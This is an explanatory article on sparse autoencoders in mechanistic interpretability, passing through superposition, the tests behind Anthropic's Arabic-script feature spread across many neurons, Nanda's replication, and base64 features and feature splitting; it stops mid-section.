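# Sparse autoencoder features that span several neurons and represent languages and encoding formats in language models

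## What are neurons, features and sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active "features". Researchers apply SAEs to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the models' raw activity is hard to read. Thousands of numbers change with every word, and many of them have no obvious meaning on their own. Features are often easier to name. Some are active on text in one script, such as Arabic, and others on text in one encoding, such as base64, a way of writing any data with 64 letters, digits and symbols. Such a feature can exist even when no single unit of the model behaves the same way, because it corresponds to a pattern across many units.

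Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Their mathematics comes from sparse coding, which dates from the 1990s. Much of the work on languages and encodings builds on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic that used sparse autoencoders to decompose a single-layer language model.

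### Tokens, neurons and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in some scripts, fragments of a single character. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout in terms that interpretability researchers still use. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network") process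 each token separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the stream into scores for the next token.

An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of weights, which yields one number per neuron. It then passes each number through a nonlinear function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix turns the neuron outputs into a vector of the stream's size, which the layer adds to the stream. A neuron is a hidden unit between the two matrices, and it outputs a single number for each token. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons and a stream of 128 coordinates.

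Those 128 numbers in the stream are not neurons, because they lack the property that makes a neuron worth examining by itself. Every layer reads the stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, so that each new coordinate was a blend of all the old ones, and adjust the matrices to compensate. The model would compute exactly the same function with different coordinates. Rotating the neurons in this way would change the function, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the inputs become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The ReLU therefore makes the neurons' own axes special, and nothing comparable happens in the stream.

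Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They randomly rotated the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model, after altering its normalisation step so that it no longer depended on the choice of coordinates. The loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed at about 3.02. In ordinary trained models, however, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reach extreme values. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it treats each weight separately. Models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the extreme values look like a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

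### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If the ReLU makes neurons special, the obvious way to read a model is to note what makes each neuron fire, meaning give an output above zero. This works for some neurons, but others are polesemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so an observer learns rather little from knowing that it fired. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Researchers now disagree about how common each kind is in large models.

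The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of weights over the neurons. The whole pattern scales up or down with the strength of the feature. Because there are more patterns than neurons, the patterns overlap, so a neuron that belongs to the patterns for both citations and Korean will fire on both.

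A toy example with four neurons and six languages shows how features can share neurons. There are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so each language can have its own pair. Each language's direction has a weight of 1/√2, about 0.71, on both neurons in its pair, which makes the direction one unit long. If Arabic is assigned neurons 1 and 2, and Arabic text activates its feature at strength 1, those two neurons each output about 0.71 and the other two output nothing.

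An output of 0.71 from neuron 1 alone could indicate Arabic, Hebrew or Korean, because all three use that neuron. Reading all four neurons together identifies the language. Each language's detector multiplies every neuron's output by that language's weight for the neuron and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product of the activity with the language's direction. For Arabic, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. For the four languages that share one neuron with Arabic it is ½, and for Thai, which shares none, it is 0. Subtracting 0.5 from every sum and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the Arabic detector on.

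| Language | Neurons | Dot product, Arabic text | Detector | Dot product, Arabic and Thai together | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hebrew | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Korean | 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Russian | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Greek | 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Thai | 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the subtraction, the detector outputs only 0.5 for a language at strength 1. Doubling the output restores it to 1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small trained networks also learned to use a negative offset to cut off the noise and larger weights to make up for the lost signal.

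Without the cut-off, the readouts for four wrong languages would each give 0.5 whenever Arabic appeared. These unwanted readings are called interference, and a purely linear readout cannot remove them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, where two features are stored along a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

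The last two columns of the table show a case where the detectors fail. Arabic and Thai share no neurons, so when both are active at strength 1, all four neurons output 0.71. The dot product is then 1 for every language, and all six detectors fire equally. Hebrew with Greek produces the same activity, and so does Korean with Russian, so no detector could distinguish the three pairs.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose each language were active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Of the tokens where any language was active, about one in forty would have two or more. If each language were active on 30% of tokens instead, that share would rise to about two thirds. Superposition therefore needs sparse features, which are inactive on most tokens and so rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed this dependence when they trained networks to store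 five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Bricken and colleagues remark that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because they are essentially mutually exclusive. A stretch of text is seldom in Arabic and Thai at once. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to share dimensions, while features that usually occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that their overlap strengthens the signal, and that this arrangement produces clusters of related meanings like those in real language models.

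Using pairs lets four neurons represent six languages instead of four, a small gain that grows quickly with the size of the layer. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and any two of them share at most one neuron. Patterns that use more neurons can be more numerous and overlap less. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that a layer can both represent and make accessible grows exponentially, as long as only a few are active at a time.

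None of this proves that real language models work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list superposition among the field's core hypotheses, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say it is unclear whether the idea is fundamentally valid or merely useful. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues explain that rotation can produce them. Even if a layer has no more features than neurons and the feature directions are all at right angles to each other, every neuron can respond to a mixture of features when those directions do not line up with the neurons.

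Bricken and colleagues found another reason a neuron can come to respond to more than one kind of text, which is why they gave up on training models whose neurons each respond to only one. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only the first kind, the model is certain of the next token there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two kinds, because it gives the lower loss.

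### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the toy example, the six directions were given. With a real model, a researcher has only the neuron outputs and must work out both the directions and how strongly each is active on each token. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. It is generally hard because it requires recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, and it is feasible only because nearly all the numbers on the long list are zero.

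Some powerful methods for finding features search for the best solution token by token. Bricken and colleagues instead used a simple autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It can handle very large amounts of data and is about as powerful as an MLP layer. The limit on its power matters because a more powerful method might find features that the model itself cannot access.

Their autoencoder takes the neuron outputs for one token as a vector **x** and computes

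$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a baseline $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the activity and takes a dot product with each row of the matrix $W_e$, which has one row per feature. It then adds an offset $\mathbf{b}_e$, which is useful when negative, and sets any negative results to zero. This is the detector from the toy example, with weights and offsets that the autoencoder learns from data. The output **f** is the list of feature strengths. The second line is the decoder, which approximates the original activity. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds back the baseline.

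Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum over all neurons of the squared difference between the true and rebuilt outputs. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

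In the toy example, an autoencoder with one feature for each of the four neurons could reconstruct the activations for Arabic text perfectly, using two features at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. An autoencoder with one feature per language could also reconstruct them perfectly, using a single feature at strength 1, if each encoder row is twice a language's direction and the offset is −1. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the penalty on total strength favours the language features. This comparison is fair only if the decoder columns have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match, without using fewer features. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length at 1.

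The L1 penalty also lowers the strengths of features that should be active. If Arabic is present at strength 1 and the autoencoder assigns it strength s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2, so the assigned strength is always too low. Two later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied the TopK version to GPT-4. In this version, the encoder keeps only the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. The JumpReLU version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. It penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

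The researcher also chooses how many features the autoencoder can learn. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from the 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 features. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million.

A sparse autoencoder can have a low loss without learning the right features. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide autoencoder could assign a separate feature to every possible activity vector. It would be perfectly sparse and accurate but would explain nothing. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat recovery of a model's real structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity. Many papers obscure this distinction by using "feature"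 both for what the model represents and for what the autoencoder learns. Sharkey and colleagues note that some researchers call the learned items "latents" to keep the two apart. From here on, "feature" means a direction that a sparse autoencoder has found, with a strength for each token. Experiments must test whether it matches anything the model uses.

### What it means for a feature to span several neurons

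Each decoder column holds one weight per neuron, and a feature spans several neurons when many of those weights are sizeable. The column's length is fixed at 1, so the squares of its weights add up to 1. A feature that matched a single neuron would have one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Each language in the toy example has two weights of 0.71, and a feature spread evenly over 512 neurons would have weights of about 0.04. A weight can be negative, which means the feature is associated with a lower output from that neuron.

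The decoder weights are the ones to examine because they specify what a feature contributes to the activity, whereas the encoder weights have to distinguish the feature from its neighbours. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions had encoder weights tilted away from one another to prevent confusion between the features.

By this measure, features are normally spread across neurons, at least in small models. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model, in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, and checked how many neurons it took to account for each decoder direction. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features, and between two and ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% had weights spread densely over the layer, which surprised Nanda. A statistical test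 still showed that the directions were not random with respect to the neurons' axes. The feature for Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' own model is also spread across neurons.

This applies to autoencoders that take the outputs of MLP neurons as input. Many later ones, including those of Gao and colleagues, use the residual stream instead. Each of their features is a direction in the residual stream, and by the rotation argument, the number of coordinates it covers means little. To compare such a feature with neurons, a researcher has to look at how the neurons behave on the same text.

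## How was a feature for Arabic script shown to spread over many neurons?

Bricken and colleagues made their fullest case for the Arabic script feature. Its sizeable decoder weights on many neurons were not enough evidence by themselves, because the autoencoder could have picked up an accident of the data or learned a blurred version of an existing Arabic neuron. The researchers therefore tested five things: whether the feature is active only on Arabic script, whether it is active on most Arabic script, whether it changes the model's predictions appropriately, whether any single neuron behaves like it, and whether a second model has a similar feature.

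### The model and the choice of features

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer, 512-neuron model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile and recorded the neuron outputs at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion samples. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion of these samples, in shuffled order and without repeats.

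The researchers built two such transformers, A and B, which differ only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Each feature's label gives its transformer, autoencoder run and number, so the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, is feature 3450 from run 1 on transformer A. Run A/1 has 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their wider analyses.

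Using a single layer makes a feature's effect on the predictions easy to calculate, because every step between the neurons and the next-token scores is linear or nearly so. But it also makes the model very weak, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this linearity may make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

Bricken and colleagues picked four features for close study, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. They chose these because a simple program can recognise all four kinds of text. Arabic and Hebrew letters, for instance, have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. They concede that this was cherry-picking, and that such a program would be hard to write for most other features, such as one for text about fantasy games. The five tests can therefore prove that such features exist,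 but they can't show how many of the 4,096 would pass.

### A score for Arabic text

To test the feature, the researchers needed a measure of where Arabic script occurs that did not depend on the autoencoder. They gave each token a score based on a stretch of text *s* that ends with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the stretch is in Arabic-script text with how probable it is in the dataset as a whole. Estimating the top half directly would require a model of Arabic. Bayes' rule avoids this, because it makes the fraction equal to

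$$\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

and Unicode nearly settles the new top half. If every character in the stretch is in an Arabic range, the probability is 1. If any character is not, the researchers set it to one in ten billion. They estimated the bottom half from a random sample of the data.

About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so P(Arabic) is about 0.0013 and a purely Arabic stretch scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. One Latin letter in the stretch lowers the score to about −16.4.

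Many Arabic letters have no token of their own in the model's vocabulary, so the model represents each one by the bytes that encode it. The letter ث, for example, becomes two one-byte tokens. A single byte is not in any Unicode range, so for these tokens Bricken and colleagues sampled places where the token occurs and used the fraction that were in Arabic script. They also scored several stretches of text ending at each token and kept the highest score, because a feature may depend on earlier tokens as well as the current one.

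The score predictably misclassifies spaces, line breaks and full stops in Arabic text. Many scripts share these characters, so they are outside the Arabic ranges, and a full stop at the end of an Arabic sentence counts as non-Arabic.

### When the feature is active

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, over 600 times the script's share of the data. The figure rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so it detects the script and cannot by itself identify the Arabic language.

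*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists three possible explanations for the other 19%. The score may be wrong, as it is for a line break on which the feature fires. Some weak activations may be the model's mistakes, which would be expected if a feature's strength reflects confidence, especially in a one-layer model that receives many letters in pieces. Or the autoencoder may have too few features, and the missing ones could appear as weak activity in the features it has.

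The study does not measure how much each explanation contributes. The DNA feature offers some support for the first explanation. Bricken and colleagues showed random examples in which that feature disagreed with the score for DNA, and the feature was right in all but two. For instance, the score had missed sequences containing a space.

The weak activations matter less than their number suggests, because a feature at strength 6 moves the model's scores about six times as far as the same feature at strength 1. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic script. Activations on other text would indicate a polysemantic neuron, so they put more effort into showing that the feature is active only on Arabic script than into showing that it is active on all of it.

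Feature A/1/3450 misses some Arabic script. In a random sample of text, it was off at five occurrences of the prefix "ال" (*al-*), the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. When a letter takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 usually fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. The autoencoder thus divides Arabic script among several features, of which A/1/3450 is the most active.

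Over 40 million tokens, the Pearson correlation between the feature's strength and the Arabic score, with a threshold at zero, was 0.74. This measure reflects both false alarms and misses. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. Here, either quantity accounts for about 55% of the variance in the other, which leaves a good deal unexplained. The relationship is still strong, given that the score ignores punctuation and other features also respond to Arabic script.

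### What the feature does to predictions

An autoencoder trained only on neuron outputs could find patterns that exist in the text but play no part in the model's computation. A feature's effect on the model's predictions is a useful check because the autoencoder's training data included nothing about how the rest of the model used those outputs.

Bricken and colleagues began with a calculation. They took the feature's direction **d** and multiplied it by the matrices that lie between the neurons and the next-token scores:

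$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{d}\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}$ is the second matrix of the MLP layer and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the unembedding. $\pi L$ approximates the normalisation step between them by removing the mean and rescaling. The result **w** has one logit weight for each token in the vocabulary. This weight is how much the token's score, or logit, rises per unit of feature strength. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the researchers shifted the weights to have a median of zero.

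Small weights can have large effects because the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential. Suppose a feature has strength 5 and its logit weight for some token is 0.5. The token's score rises by 2.5, which multiplies its odds relative to a token with zero weight by e^2.5, or about 12.

Most of the Arabic feature's logit weights are close to zero. A much smaller group of weights is far higher, and these belong to Arabic characters and the byte tokens that often begin them. When the feature is active, it should therefore make Arabic script more likely to come next.

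The calculation could still overstate the feature's role. The weights might be too small to matter at the strengths that occur in practice, or the feature might be active only where other features had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. The approximation to the normalisation step might also be poor. To rule these out, Bricken and colleagues turned to ablation, which removes a feature during a run and compares the model's predictions with and without it. They ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer, computed the feature's strength *f* at each token, and replaced the neuron outputs **x** with

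$$\mathbf{x} - f\,\mathbf{d}$$

before running the rest of the model. This changes nothing else in the activity, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

In one short passage where the feature was active on every token, ablating it made all the Arabic-script tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. Other passages, some with about half the feature strength, showed the same pattern with smaller effects. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The feature therefore helped the model predict Arabic on ordinary text.

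The researchers also tried the reverse, an early example of steering, which means strengthening a direction during a run to change what the model writes. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, a sequence with an obvious continuation. When they held A/1/3450 at the highest strength they had observed in the data, the model produced Arabic text. This is evidence that the direction can cause Arabic output, but setting the feature to its maximum after a list of numbers is artificial, so the ablations are better evidence of what it normally does.

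### The search for an Arabic neuron

Some models have fairly monosemantic neurons, and the Arabic script feature might have been just one of these. The earlier tests could not rule this out, so Bricken and colleagues looked for such a neuron in three ways.

The researchers started with the usual method of interpreting neurons, which is to list the texts that activate each one most strongly. They took the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, and only one of these 10,240 examples was in Arabic script. Of the other 19 examples for the same neuron, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. A random sample of 10,240 tokens would include about 13 in Arabic script.

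The feature's decoder weights were at least 0.1 in magnitude for 27 neurons, and the three weights with the largest magnitudes were all negative.

A random direction of length 1 across 512 neurons would have about 12 weights of at least 0.1, while the Arabic feature has 27. Those 27 weights make up at least 27% of the feature's squared length. The feature spans many neurons, but its weight is more concentrated in some of them than a random direction's would be.

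The negative weights help explain why the lists of top examples contained so little Arabic. On Arabic text, the feature's contribution lowers the activations of the three neurons with the largest weights. A researcher who looked only at what makes each neuron fire would have no reason to connect them with Arabic.

The weights alone do not prove that the feature is spread over many neurons, because neurons often fire together and several weights might largely cancel out, leaving a slightly sharpened version of one neuron's response. Bricken and colleagues therefore searched about 40 million examples for the neuron whose output had the highest correlation with the feature's strength. They trusted this method more than picking the neuron with the largest weight, because in earlier experiments it had occasionally found a similar neuron that the other method missed. Differences in the neurons'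 output ranges might explain such cases.

The neuron that best matches the feature, neuron 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean. Its logit weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average, and some are negative. Plotting the feature's logit weights against the neuron's showed that only the feature's weights cleanly separate Arabic tokens from the rest.

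Neuron 489 resembles the shared neurons in the toy example, where an output from neuron 1 could mean Arabic, Hebrew or Korean. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the Arabic feature would be "effectively invisible" to anyone who studied the model neuron by neuron. Their evidence supports this for single neurons, but they did not report whether a small group, such as five or ten neurons read together, could identify Arabic script nearly as well as the feature.

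### A matching feature in a second model

For the fifth test, the researchers trained an autoencoder of the same size on transformer B and searched it for the feature whose strength correlated most with that of A/1/3450 over 40,960,000 tokens. This was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91. It also responds to Arabic script, and at low strengths it is more specific to that script than A/1/3450 is.

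The Arabic feature matches its counterpart in B/1 more closely than most features do. Across all the features in A/1, the median correlation with the best match in B/1 was 0.72. When Bricken and colleagues matched the neurons of the two transformers in the same way, the median was 0.46.

The logit weights of the two Arabic features are much less correlated, at only 0.23. This is weak evidence against their being the same feature, because most of the difference is in tokens on which neither has much effect. The weights for Arabic tokens are high in both models. The thousands of other weights scatter around zero, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this scatter is interference from features that share the same neurons.

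A more extreme case is a pair of features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392". The two features' strengths have a correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their other weights are noise. To emphasize the weights that matter, the researchers multiplied each feature's strength at a token by its logit weight for the token that actually followed. On this measure, features that were active in the same places also tended to help with the same predictions.

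The second transformer has the same design and training data as the first, and Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. Finding a matching feature in the second transformer makes it unlikely that the Arabic feature is an accident of one set of starting weights. Both autoencoders could still have picked up a pattern in the shared data, so the evidence from ablation is also needed.

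### The Hebrew feature and neuron 489

The feature for Hebrew script, A/1/416, went through the same tests with slightly messier results.

| | Arabic script | Hebrew script |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A/1/3450 | A/1/416 |
| Correlation with the script's score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Neurons with the script in their top examples | 1 | 0 |
| Best-matching neuron | 489 | 489 |
| Best match in the second model | B/1/1334 | B/1/1901 |
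| Correlation with that match | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The Hebrew feature's strong activations are mostly on Hebrew, and many of the apparent exceptions are spaces and punctuation marks, which the score counts as non-Hebrew. Its weak activations also occur on other text, especially languages with non-Latin scripts. The correlation is lower, at 0.55, partly because a separate feature handles the first byte of most Hebrew letters. The logit weights again form two groups, with Hebrew characters and their first bytes in the higher one.

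Neuron 489 is also the closest match to the Hebrew feature, but their correlation is only 0.1. If the feature and the neuron were each simply on or off, and the neuron came on every time the feature did, a correlation that low would mean the neuron was on about a hundred times as often as the feature. Neuron 489's activation therefore gives very little information about whether a text is in Hebrew.

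The same neuron is the closest match for both the Arabic feature and the Hebrew feature. Someone who saw it fire could guess that the text was not in English, but could not tell whether it was Arabic, Hebrew, Russian or Korean. The two features easily distinguish Arabic from Hebrew, although the autoencoder computed both from the same 512 neuron outputs.

### How many neurons does a typical feature use?

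Two hand-picked features can't show what is typical, but Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), covers thousands. Its model has 2,048 neurons and a residual stream of 512 coordinates, and was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Instead of the ReLU, it uses the GELU, a smoother function of similar shape. Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, again eight per neuron, on 2 billion tokens. Training it took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Many of the features seemed interpretable, including six of the first eight he examined, excluding those that were very rarely active.

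For each feature, Nanda squared the decoder weights and calculated the shares of the total that came from the largest weight and from the next nine. He classed a feature as single-neuron if the largest share was above 35% and the next nine together contributed less than 10%. He classed a feature as dense if its top ten neurons together contributed less than 35%. The remaining features, which use very roughly ten neurons, formed the third class. By these criteria, 92% of the features were dense.

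The result surprised Nanda. Only a few neurons fire strongly on any given input, so he expected an autoencoder to benefit from learning individual neurons or small clusters of them. He could explain how a single neuron, or a sum of fewer than ten, might detect something, but he had no similar explanation for a feature that involves hundreds.

Features classed as dense can still differ widely in how concentrated they are. In a random direction across 2,048 neurons, the top ten neurons would contribute about 5% of the total. A feature whose top ten contribute 30% is six times as concentrated, yet it still counts as dense under Nanda's threshold. His second measure, kurtosis, reflects this difference because it is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. On the scale he used, it is about zero for a random direction. Almost every feature scored higher than the random directions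 he generated for comparison, and the most extreme reached about 1,700. Like the Arabic feature with its 27 sizeable weights, the typical feature in this model involves many neurons but depends on some much more than on others.

The 92% figure excludes about 60% of the autoencoder's features, which were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda could not interpret them, and found that their encoder weights all pointed in nearly the same direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an explanation that makes excluding them look reasonable. Training apparently never gave these features a useful direction, and pushed their encoder weights towards zero on most neurons. The remaining weights were on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text, where they act as an additional negative offset and keep the feature off.

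Nanda also reports that, because of a bug, his program did not keep the decoder columns at length 1. This does not affect the classification itself, because the shares within a column do not depend on its length, but it may have changed which features the autoencoder learned.

A more basic difficulty is that decoder weights describe all of the neurons' activity, including parts that the model cannot use. In Nanda's model, the second matrix of the MLP layer compresses 2,048 neuron outputs into 512 coordinates. Three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity are lost in this step and cannot affect the predictions. The model of Bricken and colleagues loses the same proportion when it compresses 512 outputs into 128 coordinates. Nanda found that a significant part of each feature's decoder weights lies in the lost dimensions. A different and possibly shorter list of neurons could therefore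 have the same effect on the model's output, so the decoder weights may overstate how many neurons the model needs for a feature. He suggested training autoencoders on the MLP layer's compressed output instead.

Nanda could not rule out that autoencoders learn noisy versions of the model's features, and that the true features involve far fewer neurons. Two papers from 2026 make this possibility harder to dismiss. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that many features of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, are "neurons in disguise".

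## What do the features for base64 and other encodings respond to?

Programs use base64 to put images, encryption keys and other data into places that accept only text. Base64 consists of ordinary Latin letters, digits and two symbols, whereas Arabic script has its own Unicode range. A model can therefore recognise base64 only by how its characters are combined.

The conversion takes three bytes at a time. Three bytes contain 24 bits, which base64 divides into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, and each number has its own character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, then the ten digits, + and /. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces in a row become:

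| Six bits | 001000 | 000010 | 000000 | 100000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Character | I | C | A | g |

Three spaces are therefore ICAg, and six are ICAgICAg. The longer string later gave researchers the clue they needed to explain a puzzling feature.

### The main base64 feature

Bricken and colleagues ran the same kinds of tests on the base64 feature, A/1/2357, as on the Arabic one. They scored text with the same likelihood ratio, this time treating base64 as a random sequence of the 64 characters. Under this assumption, any particular four-character string has a probability of 1 in 64⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. The word "with" is far more common than that in real text, so it gets a low score, while a string such as "Bq8m" is rarer than that and gets a high one.

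The correlation between this score and the feature's strength was only 0.38, against 0.74 for the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the score being too broad. Hexadecimal strings also score highly because they look so unlike ordinary text, but a separate feature responds to them. A/1/2357 also misses some real base64, mainly single digits, which another feature covers. After looking at random examples from each level of activation, the researchers judged A/1/2357 to be quite specific to base64. Because the score is so broad, that judgement depends more on reading examples than it did for Arabic.

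The feature's effect on predictions fits its label, since its logit weights are highest for tokens that occur mainly in base64. But the boundary between base64 tokens and other tokens is less sharp than for Arabic, because a token can be common both in base64 and elsewhere. For example, "fr" is also an abbreviation for French. If the feature raised the score of "fr" as much as that of a string like "zf", the model might predict "fr" too often, because it may already assign "fr" a higher probability based on its use in French.

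The neuron that best matches the feature, neuron 470, has a correlation of only 0.18 with it. This neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and it mostly promotes other tokens, such as filename endings. Bricken and colleagues think the neuron may help represent base64 while mainly doing other things. In the second transformer, the autoencoder found a base64 feature, B/1/2165, that has a correlation of 0.85 with the first. Base64 features appeared so reliably that the researchers began using them as a quick check that a training run had worked.

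### How one base64 feature becomes three

The number of base64 features grows with the size of the autoencoder. The run with 512 features has one, A/0/45, which seems to activate on every token of a base64 string. The run with 4,096 features has three, which together activate on roughly the same tokens, and the run with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting when a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

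Two of the three base64 features are fairly simple. A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters, and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. They promote almost the same tokens, except that A/1/2364 gives much lower weights to digits. Having three features at first looked like a fault in the method, because there was no obvious reason for a model to need more than one.

This difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". The token after a single-digit token therefore can't begin with a digit, even when the string is random. In random base64, the next character would otherwise be a digit 10 times in 64, or about 16% of the time. Ruling out all ten digits makes each of the other 54 characters about 19% more likely, which slightly improves prediction after every single-digit token in a base64 string.

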